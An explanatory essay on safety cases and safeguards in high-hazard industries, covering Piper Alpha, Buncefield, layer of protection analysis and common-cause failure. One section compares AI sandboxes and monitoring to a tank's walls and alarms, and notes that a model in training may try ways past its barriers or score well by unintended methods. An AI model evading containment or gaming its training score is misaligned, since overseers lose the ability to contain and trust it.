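# Safeguards and Safety Cases for High-Risk Systems, and How Procedure Can Replace Safety

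## Safeguards, safety cases and residual risk

Oil platforms, chemical plants, nuclear power stations and aircraft can each kill many people in a single accident. The companies that run them protect people with safeguards such as valves, alarms, walls, rules and trained crews. In several industries they also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A regulator examines the argument and in some industries can forbid operation until satisfied with it. Developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have recently begun to adopt safety cases.

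Whether a safeguard exists, whether someone has documented it and whether it reduces the danger are separate questions. Companies and regulators have often treated an answer to one as an answer to all three, sometimes with fatal results.

### The basic terms

A hazard is a condition or source that can lead to harm, such as the petrol stored in a depot tank that a pipeline refills every few days. The British government's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) counts damage to property and the environment, and economic loss, as harm, along with injury. Britain's main workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines risk in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) as the chance that a hazard will adversely affect someone or something of value in a stipulated way. One risk from the petrol is the chance in any year that the tank overflows, catches fire and kills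 a depot worker. The hazard is the same whether the tank is in an empty field or beside a school, but the risks are very different.

HSE treats the storage of petrol as the hazard, though it accepts that one could argue the real hazard is petrol's flammability and storage is only a circumstance. It focuses on storage because that leads to things a company can change. The company can store no petrol, store less of it, switch to a safer substance, or build a better tank.

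A safeguard, or layer, is any device, design feature, rule or human action meant to prevent a hazard from causing harm or to limit the harm. The depot might have a gauge that an operator watches during filling, an alarm that sounds when the level gets too high, a switch that closes the inlet valve automatically, a wall around the tank to hold a spill, and a foam system for fires. Defence in depth means using several safeguards, so that harm requires more than one to fail. But counting the layers can overstate the protection. If the gauge and the alarm both take their reading from the same float, a stuck float disables both.

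Residual risk is the risk that remains with all safeguards in their actual state. Guidance for employers, such as the Irish Health and Safety Authority's *Hazard and Risk*, usually describes it as the risk that remains after a company has implemented its control measures, and it is easy to confuse those with the measures the company has written down. Suppose a technician disables the automatic switch for a test and forgets to turn it back on. The residual risk has gone up, even though no drawing or procedure has changed.

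### Prescriptive rules and goal-setting regulation

Someone has to decide when the residual risk is low enough. Under prescriptive regulation, the state decides in advance and in detail, for example by requiring operators to fit a certain type of valve and test it every six months. Under goal-setting regulation, the state sets the required result, and the operator chooses how to achieve it and must show that it has done so.

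*Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a paper by an Australian offshore safety official, illustrates the difference with two British rules for machinery. The Power Press Regulations of 1965 barred anyone from using a press after its tools were set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act of 1961 required only that "every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", without specifying which parts were dangerous or what kind of fence was adequate.

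One advantage of prescription is that an inspector at the depot can see in minutes whether the valve is there. Many people also attributed a dramatic fall in accidents to the power press rules and their active enforcement, although Wilkinson doubts that anyone did the research to isolate the cause. But the operator of an unusual tank can install every item on the list and still miss how that tank is likely to fail. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of practice in six British industries, reports the usual criticisms that compliance with detailed rules encourages bureaucratic safety management in which nobody properly understands the risks, and that it can hold back industries whose technology changes quickly.

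Goal-setting puts the work on the operator, who knows the plant best, and it needs a standard for how far risk must be reduced. In Britain, the operator must reduce risk to a level "as low as is reasonably practicable". Barrell (1992), then head of HSE's offshore division, explained the test in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*. The operator may weigh the risk against the time, trouble, cost and physical difficulty of avoiding it, and need not act where these are so disproportionate to the risk that nobody could reasonably expect it to. The burden of proof stays with the operator. To leave a second shut-off switch off the petrol tank, the depot must show that the expense is out of proportion to the risk the switch would remove, not just that the switch is expensive.

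A risk that passes this test is tolerable, but HSE says this does not mean everyone finds it acceptable. Society puts up with the risk to secure a benefit and trusts that someone is controlling the risk properly. HSE also holds that some risks are intolerable whatever the benefit.

The two kinds of regulation overlap more than they seem to. In the offshore system that Wilkinson describes, the operator's own account of how it will run the installation becomes binding once the regulator accepts it, and operating in any other way is an offence. In effect, the operator writes its own detailed rules and the state enforces them. Wilkinson therefore rejects the idea that a safety case amounts to self-regulation. He thinks the system works only with a competent, independent regulator that has the legal power to stop the activity.

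### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

British nuclear licensing produced the first safety cases. In 1957 a plutonium production reactor at Windscale caught fire, and the government responded with a licensing law and a nuclear inspectorate, as Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* recounts. Under the *Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959*, a minister could attach safety conditions to each site's licence. In the early 1970s the inspectorate stopped work on new reactors at Hartlepool because one inspector was unhappy with the boiler design, and the redesign took nearly 18 months. The national electricity utility was alarmed that inspectors might demand such changes late in construction. Partly as a commercial precaution, it began to submit a preliminary safety report before building started, and these reports were one ancestor of the safety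 case.

*Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case* (Conlin, Brabazon and Lee, 2003) quotes the licence condition on safety documents, which now requires them to "justify safety" from a plant's design through its operation to decommissioning. The paper also traces the spread of the idea to large chemical sites, which had to produce safety reports from 1984, after an explosion at Flixborough in 1974 killed 28 workers and a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy in 1976 led to European legislation. The 1984 rules did not apply offshore.

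On 6 July 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform, about 110 miles off Aberdeen, exploded and burned. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, as did two rescuers. The fire destroyed most of the physical evidence, but the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), an American engineering body's summary of the public inquiry, gives the most likely sequence. A crew had removed a relief valve from the pipework of a spare pump and loosely fitted a blank plate in its place. The platform managed such work with permits, written forms meant to keep anyone from starting equipment that others had taken apart. One permit covered the pump's repair and another covered the valve work, but neither referred to the other. The supervisor of the valve job suspended his permit at the end of the shift without telling the operators how far the job had got. When the working pump later failed,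 the control room knew only about the repair permit. Operators restarted the spare pump, light hydrocarbons leaked past the plate, and the vapour ignited.

Several safeguards were meant to prevent deaths after an explosion like that one, but 167 people died. The crew had set the diesel fire pumps to manual start to protect divers in the water, although a 1983 audit had recommended ending this practice, and after the explosion nobody could reach the pumps. Even with the pumps running, the sprinklers might not have helped much, because tests that May had found about half the sprinkler heads blocked in the part of the platform where the fire was worst. The company required weekly evacuation drills but recorded only 13 in one six-month period. About a year before the disaster, an engineering report had warned management that a large gas fire could make evacuation difficult. Managers thought such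 a fire unlikely because of the protective systems already on the platform, but those systems did not protect the sections of gas pipe whose failure later destroyed it.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, reported in November 1990 and made 106 recommendations. The Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, summarised the findings in Parliament (Hansard, 1990). Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found deficiencies, and the operator, Occidental, had been successfully prosecuted over some of them. But the inspections had neglected how the company managed safety. Cullen judged that senior managers were too easily satisfied that all was well. They relied on the absence of bad news about the permit system, although the company had already pleaded guilty in a case over a worker's death to which a fault in that system had contributed.

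Cullen's main recommendation was that the operator of every installation should submit a safety case to a single regulator. The case would cover the company's management of safety, its controls on major hazards, and the provision of a temporary refuge and a way off the platform. He also recommended that new regulations mostly set goals, with some detailed rules kept where needed. The government accepted the whole report. The regulations came into force in 1993, and from the end of November 1995 nobody could lawfully operate an installation in British waters without an accepted case. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) put the industry's costs up to that point at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion.

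Barrell stressed how far this went beyond the rules for chemical sites. Onshore operators only had to supply certain information, whereas offshore operators had to demonstrate that their arrangements were adequate, and the regulator had to accept or reject the demonstration. Yet Cullen saw the regulator as the secondary reader and, as Sujan and colleagues note, wanted the case above all to assure the operators themselves that they had been systematic and thorough. Wilkinson gives an example of this working as intended. The owners of a 1970s platform had modified it to take an extra pipeline. While writing their case, they discovered that long stretches of pressure relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and they spent about £6 million fixing this.

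### How procedure can replace safety

Piper Alpha had permits, audits, inspections and a drill schedule, though no one required it to have a safety case. Adding one to such a platform could have produced just another document. Procedure can replace safety in three ways, which call for different remedies.

A safeguard can be documented and still not work. The sprinklers on Piper Alpha were part of the platform's fire protection, but about half of those tested in the worst-hit area could not have delivered water. Wilkinson reports that after safety cases were introduced, regulators still found poor installations whose cases made conditions look better than they were. He also reports well-run installations whose cases made them look worse than they were. The quality of a safety case is therefore weak evidence of the plant's condition, and somebody has to inspect the plant itself.

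A safeguard that works as designed can also lead people to take more risk. An operator who trusts the automatic switch on the petrol tank may stop watching the gauge and fill the tank closer to the top. Some of the added safety is then traded for faster or fuller deliveries, and the depot is less safe than one would calculate from the operator's old behaviour. The managers who dismissed the fire warning on Piper Alpha come close to this pattern, but the systems they trusted did not cover the danger in question. The episode is therefore better evidence of misplaced confidence than of how people behave when a safeguard works.

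Attention is also limited. A depot supervisor who spends the shift completing checklists may never walk past the flange that has started to drip. When HSE commissioned a survey of offshore managers in the mid-1990s, many complained of bureaucracy and said the volume of new legislation weighed most on the offshore supervisors who had to oversee and document procedures. These were the opinions of managers who broadly supported the safety case regime, and they do not show that any supervisor missed a hazard. Still, paperwork could plausibly distract supervisors in this way, and regulators helped to create the burden. According to Wilkinson, HSE's inspectors at first pressed for great detail, partly because a vague promise is hard to enforce, and the documents grew until they were of little use to the people running the plant. Some older nuclear installations had safety cases consisting of thousands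 of separate documents.

The difficulty has persisted. In June 2026 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now licenses British nuclear sites, replaced two of its guides for inspectors with a single shorter one. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) describes the aim as helping operators return their safety cases to their original purpose as practical, operational documents. The need for such a programme suggests that the paperwork does not stay in proportion by itself, even under a regulator with more than half a century of experience.

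### Why AI developers borrow these methods

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Much of its behaviour comes from training rather than from code its developer wrote line by line. Training includes reinforcement-learning runs, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring process rates the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model towards whatever scored well, which is sometimes a method nobody intended. If the model can operate software and reach outside systems, it is a hazard in the same sense as the stored petrol. Developers therefore run it in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep it from reaching outside systems, and add monitoring, in which people or other programs examine what the model does and can raise an alarm or halt it. The sandbox does roughly the job of the wall around the tank, and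 monitoring does roughly that of the gauge and the alarm. Unlike petrol, however, a model in training may try different ways past its barriers.

Detailed rules work poorly for such systems because there is no long accident record to base them on, and a rule that specifies a particular device can be out of date within months. The developer also knows far more about its model than any inspector does. Much the same conditions favoured goal-setting regulation in other fast-changing industries. They leave the developer with the duty Cullen gave the oil companies, which is to make the case for safety and have someone else test it.

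## Choose the safeguards and calculate the remaining risk

Anyone arguing that a system is safe must first find out what can go wrong. They can then remove the avoidable hazards, decide how much risk from the others is tolerable, and choose safeguards that bring the risk below that level. In the process industries, engineers often check their choice with a short multiplication called layer of protection analysis. Most mistakes are in the numbers they enter, especially the risk reduction they credit to alarms and the people who respond to them.

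### Finding what can go wrong

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers and operators go through a plant's drawings one section at a time. They apply guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to each flow, level, temperature and pressure. For each deviation this suggests, they ask what could cause it and what would follow. For the pipe that fills a depot's petrol tank, "more flow" might lead someone to ask whether the pipeline company can raise the pumping rate without telling the depot.

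To build a fault tree, an analyst starts from one unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They join failures with "and" if all of them must happen and with "or" if any one is enough. If the failures are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at each "and". At each "or", adding them gives a good approximation when they are small. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) gives the figures from one fuel company's tree for a tank alarm. The alarm would fail to prevent an overfill if the gauge failed (0.017) and the supervisor also missed the wrong reading during hourly checks (0.021), or if the supervisor did not act (0.078), or if the telephone link to the pipeline company failed (0.00016). The total probability is about 0.079. Nearly all of it comes from the supervisor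 not acting, so a better gauge would have barely reduced it.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) partly because accidents can happen when no component has broken. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, with the instructions each one gives and the information it gets back. For every instruction, the analyst asks what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it was unsafe, gave it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon or continued it too long. For example, an operator might leave the tank's inlet valve open because the screen still shows an old level. Leveson's companion method, CAST, is for accidents that have already happened. *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) applies it to an explosion at a British fuel depot and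 highlights that news of gauge faults did not get from the control room to the operations manager.

All these methods depend on people thinking of the right failures. Any failure they forget adds nothing to the total, so the system looks safer than it is. Chambers and his co-authors, who worked at HSE's research laboratory, had figures from 15 studies of tank overfill. None described how the company had identified the failures it included, so a reader could not tell what the company had left out.

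### Removing the hazard first

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, argued in the 1970s that engineers were too quick to add protective equipment to plants that could have held smaller amounts of dangerous material. He summed this up as "what you don't have, can't leak". His approach, inherently safer design, is to keep less of the dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, use it under milder conditions, or simplify the plant so that mistakes are harder to make. When a company removes a hazard, it doesn't need to test or maintain a safeguard against it.

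The hierarchy of controls ranks safeguards by the same preference. The usual version puts eliminating the hazard first, followed by substitution, engineering controls such as walls and automatic valves, administrative controls such as rules and training, and finally protective clothing. HSE likewise wants employers to eliminate risks or combat them at source, and to prefer measures that protect everyone over those that protect individuals. The lower options mostly depend on people doing the right thing every time, whereas a wall around the tank holds a spill even if the operator hasn't noticed it.

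Reducing one part of a hazard can increase another. A depot that halves the size of its tank needs about twice as many deliveries for the same sales, and each delivery is another chance to overfill the tank. A smaller potential spill may well justify the extra deliveries, but the company has to count both effects. A business that sells petrol has to store some, so it still has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

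### Setting a tolerable risk

HSE traces its figures for tolerable risk to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose report recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on the subject. HSE now sets the upper limit at a risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, and 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public on whom someone else imposes the risk. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable and would not usually ask for further measures. The upper limits are lenient compared with what industries achieve. In British construction, for example, the actual rate in 1999/2000 was 1 in 21,438, so a workplace that only just met the limit for workers would be about twenty times as deadly as the average building site.

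Between the limits, the operator must reduce the risk as low as is reasonably practicable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major-hazard sites and since withdrawn, turned this into two questions for the operator: what more could you do, and why have you not done it? If the operator cited cost, inspectors could compare the cost of the measure with the value of the harm it would prevent, counting one statistical death as about £1.65 million at 2008 prices. The operator had to accept costs greater than the benefit, up to a multiple that grew with the risk. The guidance mentioned a suggested maximum of 10 but stated that it was unclear how the multiple should change with risk.

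Suppose an extra alarm would cut one worker's risk of death by 45 in a million a year for 20 years. That prevents 0.0009 of a statistical death, which is worth about £1,500, or £15,000 with a factor of 10. Avoided fire damage and clean-up costs might add a great deal more. But an operator who counted only the risk of death could use this calculation to reject quite ordinary equipment. HSE ruled out this argument by treating authoritative good practice as the minimum, whatever the risk estimate, so operators could use the calculation only to decide whether to do more.

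HSE's limits on individual risk cover everything that could kill a person, whereas a layer of protection analysis covers one sequence of events at a time. A company therefore has to give each sequence only a share of the total risk. If a depot worker faces ten sequences and the company allows a risk of death of 1 in 100,000 a year for each, the worker's total is 1 in 10,000, which is a tenth of HSE's limit for workers but a hundred times the broadly acceptable level. If the company allowed the full 1 in 1,000 for each, every calculation could pass while the worker's total was ten times the limit.

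*Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) reports that companies often get this step wrong. The paper draws on its writers' experience as risk consultants, so it gives no error rate. Some companies confuse the risk to an individual with the risk to a group. A fire that kills one operator and an explosion that kills him and 99 neighbours can pose the same individual risk to him, though the explosion is plainly worse. HSE published a separate figure for large accidents, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it would happen more than once in 5,000 years.

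### Calculating with independent layers

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) starts with an initiating event, the failure that sets off the sequence, and an estimate of how many times a year it happens. The analyst multiplies this estimate by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. The analyst then multiplies by the chance of any other condition that harm requires, such as a source of ignition or a person nearby. These conditions are called conditional modifiers. The result is the yearly frequency of the harm, which the company compares with its target.

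A safeguard must meet three conditions to receive credit. It must be able to stop the sequence on its own. It must be an independent protection layer, meaning that it works even if the initiating failure has occurred or any other safeguard has failed. And people outside the design team must be able to check it through tests and records. The first condition applies to the whole chain from detection to action. An alarm needs a working sensor, a sounder, an operator who hears it and has time to respond, and a valve that closes. If the company cannot say which valve the operator is supposed to close, the alarm does not yet count as a layer.

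Engineers rate automatic safety systems, which detect a dangerous condition and act without waiting for a person, by safety integrity level (SIL). When needed, a SIL 1 system fails between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 times, a SIL 2 system between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and a SIL 3 system between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Each level also requires a set degree of rigour in design, installation and upkeep, because failure rates for worn-out parts don't account for software mistakes. Under BS EN 61511, the standard for the process industries, an operator may not claim that an ordinary control or alarm system built outside these requirements fails less than 1 in 10 times when needed, however good the operator's own data.

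In this example, a petrol tank has a gauge, an alarm that prompts an operator to stop filling, and an automatic trip that closes the inlet valve. The figures below are invented, and the company's target for a fatal fire from this sequence is 10 in a million a year. For simplicity, we assume that anyone present dies.

| Step | Alarm has its own sensor | Alarm reads the failed gauge |
|---|---|---|
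| Gauge fails | 0.1 a year | 0.1 a year |
| Alarm and operator fail to stop the filling | 0.1 | 1 (no credit) |
| Automatic trip fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Vapour ignites | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A person is present | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fatal fire | 5 in a million a year | 50 in a million a year |

With separate sensors, the tank's risk is well below the target. An alarm that reads the gauge fails when the gauge does, so it can't be counted as a safeguard, and the risk is then five times the target. Less obvious links, such as one crew maintaining both devices, need separate common-cause calculations.

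The alarm's wiring also determines how reliable the trip must be. If the alarm is independent, a SIL 1 trip that fails 1 time in 50 just meets the target. If it isn't, the trip can fail no more than 1 time in 500, which requires a SIL 2 system. A company that wrongly treats the alarm as independent may therefore buy a SIL 1 trip when it needs a SIL 2 one.

Small changes in the other figures matter too. If the alarm's hardware and the operator each fail with probability 0.1, the layer as a whole fails with probability 0.19, and the best case in the table rises from 5 to 9.5 in a million. The probability of ignition is harder to estimate. Chambers and colleagues cite Kletz's suggestion that it might be as high as 0.5 for a large vapour cloud, and they add that even this could now be low. At 0.5, the tank with separate sensors would be at 25 in a million and would miss its target. An analyst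 can check this in a minute by changing one number, but only one of the studies reviewed included such a sensitivity test.

### How testing changes the numbers

A trip that has seized usually gives no sign of it. It stays that way until the tank overfills or somebody tests it. Suppose the trip fails at a constant rate of λ times a year and a crew tests it every T years, repairing any fault they find. The chance that it is already broken is close to zero just after a test and grows to about λT just before the next one. Averaged over the interval, this gives

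probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

A trip that fails 0.02 times a year has an average probability of failure of 0.01 if the crew tests it annually, and 0.05 if they test it every five years. (The exact five-year value is about 0.048, because the formula is an approximation that works best when λT is small.) In the example above, the longer interval would raise the result from 5 to 25 in a million with an independent alarm, and from 50 to 250 in a million with a shared gauge, even though the tank, the trip and the drawings had not changed.

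A wrong test interval in the formula can easily make a safeguard look more reliable than it is. One company in the review by Chambers and colleagues wrote that it tested a radar gauge once a year, but its calculation used an interval of one month, so one of the two was wrong. The calculation gave a failure probability of 0.00037. An annual test would have given about 0.0045, which is twelve times as high.

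Testing at the correct interval is useful only if the test covers the whole chain. A crew that checks the sensor but never closes the valve doesn't find out whether the valve will close. The crew also has to leave the equipment working afterwards, and only an audit can establish that they did the test at all.

### Buncefield

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering unleaded petrol into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil storage depot in Hemel Hempstead, near London. *Buncefield*, published by the COMAH Competent Authority, the joint regulator of major-hazard sites, describes an accident that resembles the right-hand column of the table with the trip also removed.

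At 3.05 the next morning the gauge stuck. The control room screen showed a steady level while the tank went on filling. Three alarms set at successively higher levels depended on the same gauge, so none sounded, and the supervisors usually relied on alarms to know when to act. A separate high-level switch should then have closed the pipeline valves and sounded a final alarm, but it did not work. At 5.37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof. A white vapour cloud spread until it was about 360 metres across. People saw it and raised the alarm, and at 6.01 somebody pressed the fire button, which started the firewater pump. A spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud.

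The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire engulfed over 20 tanks and lasted five days. Nobody died, but the regulators thought there might have been more casualties if the explosion had not happened early on a Sunday. HSE's *Buncefield response* records that courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

The tank had a gauge, three alarms and an automatic switch, but the gauge and alarms were only one safeguard because a single stuck part disabled all four. The gauge had stuck 14 times between 31 August and 11 December, a rate of about 50 times a year. Most of these failures did not bring the tank close to overflowing, since supervisors could often free the gauge by raising it and letting it settle. But an analyst who took the commonly assumed rate of 0.1 a year from a standard table would have underestimated the failure rate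 by a factor of about 500. The depot's own experience would have revealed the error, but supervisors logged only some of the faults, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge was failing.

The high-level switch had a test lever. Raising the lever imitated a full tank, and lowering it disabled the switch, so a padlock was supposed to hold it level between tests. The maintenance contractor did not fit the padlock, apparently thinking it was there to prevent tampering. After a test, the lever could stay in the lower position or drop into it. More frequent tests would not have fixed this, because each one was another chance to leave the switch disabled. The lower position had no purpose on Tank 912, since it was useful only for detecting low levels in other tanks. After the accident, the manufacturer added a pin that stopped the lever from going below the horizontal. This applied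 Kletz's principle to a safeguard, because removing the dangerous position was the simplest protection against it.

Tank 912 had also spent periods with no working switch. Staff knew by the first week of April 2004 that the old one was broken, but kept using the tank and did not get a replacement until 1 July. In those three months alone, the switch was unavailable for about a quarter of the year, compared with the 1 per cent assumed for the trip in the worked example. The neighbouring Tank 911, a busy petrol tank, had run without a switch for at least nine months.

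Other safeguards on the site were equally doubtful. The control screen showed a red emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected to the valves. The supervisors could not shut two of the three incoming pipelines from their control room and had to telephone another terminal to have them closed. Shortly before the explosion, the flow from one of these pipelines rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. A HAZOP team should consider this kind of increase when it examines "more flow".

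Accounts differ on whether the depot already had another alarm that could have caught the stuck gauge. The regulators write that later versions of the gauging system could warn when the measured level stayed still during filling, which implies that the depot needed an upgrade. According to a European Commission account, the installed system could already compare a tank's expected movement with its actual movement, but apparently nobody had set up this function correctly for Tank 912 that night. If so, somebody could have put the missing safeguard in place in a few minutes, without an upgrade.

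### Errors in the operators' calculations

The official investigation recommended that depots like Buncefield fit an automatic overfill system physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge. A task group from industry and the regulators proposed layer of protection analysis (LOPA) as the common way to decide how reliable the system had to be, and companies had until June 2007 to complete their assessments. UKOPA (2008), from the association of British pipeline operators, notes that the regulators had already found fundamental errors in a sample of these assessments.

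HSE then gave its laboratory the 15 studies and asked it to find out what was going wrong. Chambers and colleagues examined seven in detail, chosen to represent the different sites and ways of delivering fuel. They worked from the documents alone and warned that some of their comments might therefore be wrong. We also cannot infer from 15 studies supplied by inspectors how common each error was across the industry. Even so, the same errors kept recurring, and most are visible in the companies' own figures.

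The most common problem was that companies took numbers from the tables in BS EN 61511 without showing that they suited the site. This was especially doubtful for human error, which depends on how busy the operator is and what the task involves. One company even used some values that the task group had made up to illustrate the method in its worked example.

Many studies failed to show that their layers were independent. Two alarms often shared a level sensor or a programmable controller, the small computer that processes the signals. In one study the same operator had to respond to both alarms, so both could fail if that person was distracted. Several companies also claimed a failure probability below 0.1 for ordinary alarm systems, which the standard does not allow. Many did not say whether their figures included the valves and pumps needed to stop the flow.

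Some companies divided an initiating event into small steps, gave each a low probability and multiplied them as though they were independent. In one study of ethanol deliveries by ship, the company multiplied 14 deliveries a year by 0.001 for excess fuel on board, 0.001 for an inspector missing it, and 0.1 for an operator failing to notice while monitoring the transfer. The result was about one such event in 700,000 years. The study's total for all initiating events was one in roughly 4,300 years. Another company, with 192 petrol deliveries a year, used a detailed method for assessing human error and estimated nearly 12 initiating events a year. Its total was about 50,000 times as high, though it had only about 14 times as many deliveries. Chambers and colleagues thought the higher figure might be too cautious, but differences between the sites can hardly explain a gap of that size.

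### How alarms and procedures make a calculation pass

Every factor below 1 lowers the calculated risk, whether or not it represents real protection. These factors are easiest to add for alarms and procedures, because a company can usually find another person who might notice a problem or another instruction that someone ought to follow. It has to install an extra valve on the plant before counting it, but it can add a factor of 0.1 for "operator monitors transfer" just by editing the spreadsheet.

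The ethanol study included that factor in the initiating event and then gave credit again to operators monitoring the gauge as a protection layer. If both entries describe the same operator looking at the same gauge, the second adds no protection but cuts the calculated risk by a further factor of five. Another company applied a factor of 0.2 for staff training and 0.5 for fire alarms and emergency procedures. Chambers and colleagues said it should remove both. Training is one of the reasons an operator responds to an alarm, so a company that assumes a fairly reliable operator has already counted the effect of training.

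The tank whose alarm reads the failed gauge had a risk of 50 in a million a year, five times the target. Multiplying that by the two factors, 0.2 and 0.5, reduces it to 5 in a million, the same as for the tank with a separate alarm. The calculated risk now meets the target, although nothing about the tank has changed.

Companies can also claim credit for equipment they do not have. One study put the probability that an overflow would go unnoticed at only 0.019 by counting two vapour and liquid detectors that the company might install. Without them, the site relied on an operator who walked round every two hours, so the probability should have been at least 0.75, about 40 times as high.

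The errors in the LOPA studies did not always lead to bad decisions. Some of the assumptions were too pessimistic, and 11 of the 15 studies recommended a new or replacement system built to a safety integrity level (SIL), usually with automatic closure of the inlet valve. Chambers and colleagues considered this a good position given the problems with the data. Consultants had written many of the studies, and they may have trusted their engineering judgement more than their calculated totals. One consultant recommended a SIL 2 system although the calculation required only SIL 1.

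That is somewhat reassuring, but it means the decision was sound for reasons the calculation did not include. Later guidance from the industry and its regulators, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, devotes more than 40 pages to applying LOPA to a single problem, storage tank overflow. The method is quick only for someone who knows the plant well enough to notice when a number is absurd.

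The total needs the most care when it leads a company to change nothing. Three of the 15 studies found that the existing systems met the target. One of them covered the site with the ethanol deliveries, which relied on operators to shut down the transfer by hand. Chambers and colleagues did not accept that study's frequencies. They wanted a further check that used human error rates for that site and the gauge's reliability in service, and that included the valves and ship's pumps the study had left out.

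## Test whether the safeguards can fail together

Layer of protection analysis multiplies probabilities as though the failure of one safeguard did not change the chance that another fails. For any two safeguards A and B, independent or not,

chance that both fail = chance that A fails × chance that B fails given that A has failed

For the petrol tank's gauge (A) and alarm (B), the last term was 0.1 with separate sensors and 1 with a shared one. Many real pairs of safeguards have a value somewhere in between.

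*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains that multiplying failure probabilities is appealing because it can prove levels of reliability that tests cannot. American regulators want each safety-critical element of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can show this in a laboratory. But if two duplicate parts each fail with probability 0.0001 over some period, and the manufacturer treats them as independent, the calculated chance of losing both is 0.00000001. This ten-thousandfold reduction requires no extra tests, but it depends entirely on the assumption of independence.

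In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. Volcanic ash had clogged all four engines, and they restarted only after the aircraft descended out of the ash cloud. In July 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three of its hydraulic systems. In 1996 the guidance computer of the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced a number too large to handle, and an identical backup shut down at almost the same moment for the same reason. A fifth engine or a third identical computer would not have helped, because the same cause would have disabled it too.

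### The beta-factor model

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more safeguards from one shared cause. The nuclear industry has led the study of such failures since an American reactor safety report of 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides. The simplest way to put them into a calculation is the beta-factor model. The analyst assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable every channel at once, and that the rest are independent. (A channel is one of several duplicate devices doing the same job.) For two channels that each fail with probability p,

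chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose two channels each fail with probability 0.01, and 10 per cent of each one's failures come from causes that disable both. The probability that they fail together is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011, and nearly all of it comes from the shared causes. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01, which assumes the channels fail independently, gives 0.0001, about eleven times too low.

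The formula also helps a company decide what to buy. A third channel of the same kind would reduce the result only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, because the shared causes would remain. Keeping two channels and halving β would reduce it to 0.00059. A different make of sensor, or a different maintenance crew for one of the channels, may therefore do more good than another copy of the same equipment.

The same arithmetic works, more roughly, for different kinds of safeguards. In the previous section's example of a petrol tank with separate sensors, one crew could maintain both the alarm and the automatic trip. If a tenth of the trip's failures come from mistakes that also disable the alarm, the chance that both fail rises from 0.001 to about 0.0019, and the risk of a fatal fire rises from 5 to about 9.5 in a million per year. That just meets the company's target of 10, with almost no margin for error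 in the other figures.

β is hard to estimate because a single plant seldom has enough double failures. The international standard IEC 61508 suggests the model and gives a procedure for choosing a value for β, but the choice still depends on the analyst's judgement of how much the channels have in common. The model is also crude for three or more channels, because it assumes that every shared cause disables all of them. Nuclear analysts often use more detailed versions in which a cause may disable only two of three channels.

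### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Duplicate pumps can wear out at different times, but two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming to address this problem. Several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, the computer runs all the versions, and a voting program takes the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

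John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind the STPA method, tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at two American universities to each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students knew the purpose of the experiment and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated acceptance tests, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from every version. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million. They estimated that the million cases represented about twenty years of operation.

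Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, but the evidence was stronger than that level suggests, because the count was about 100 standard deviations above the expected value.

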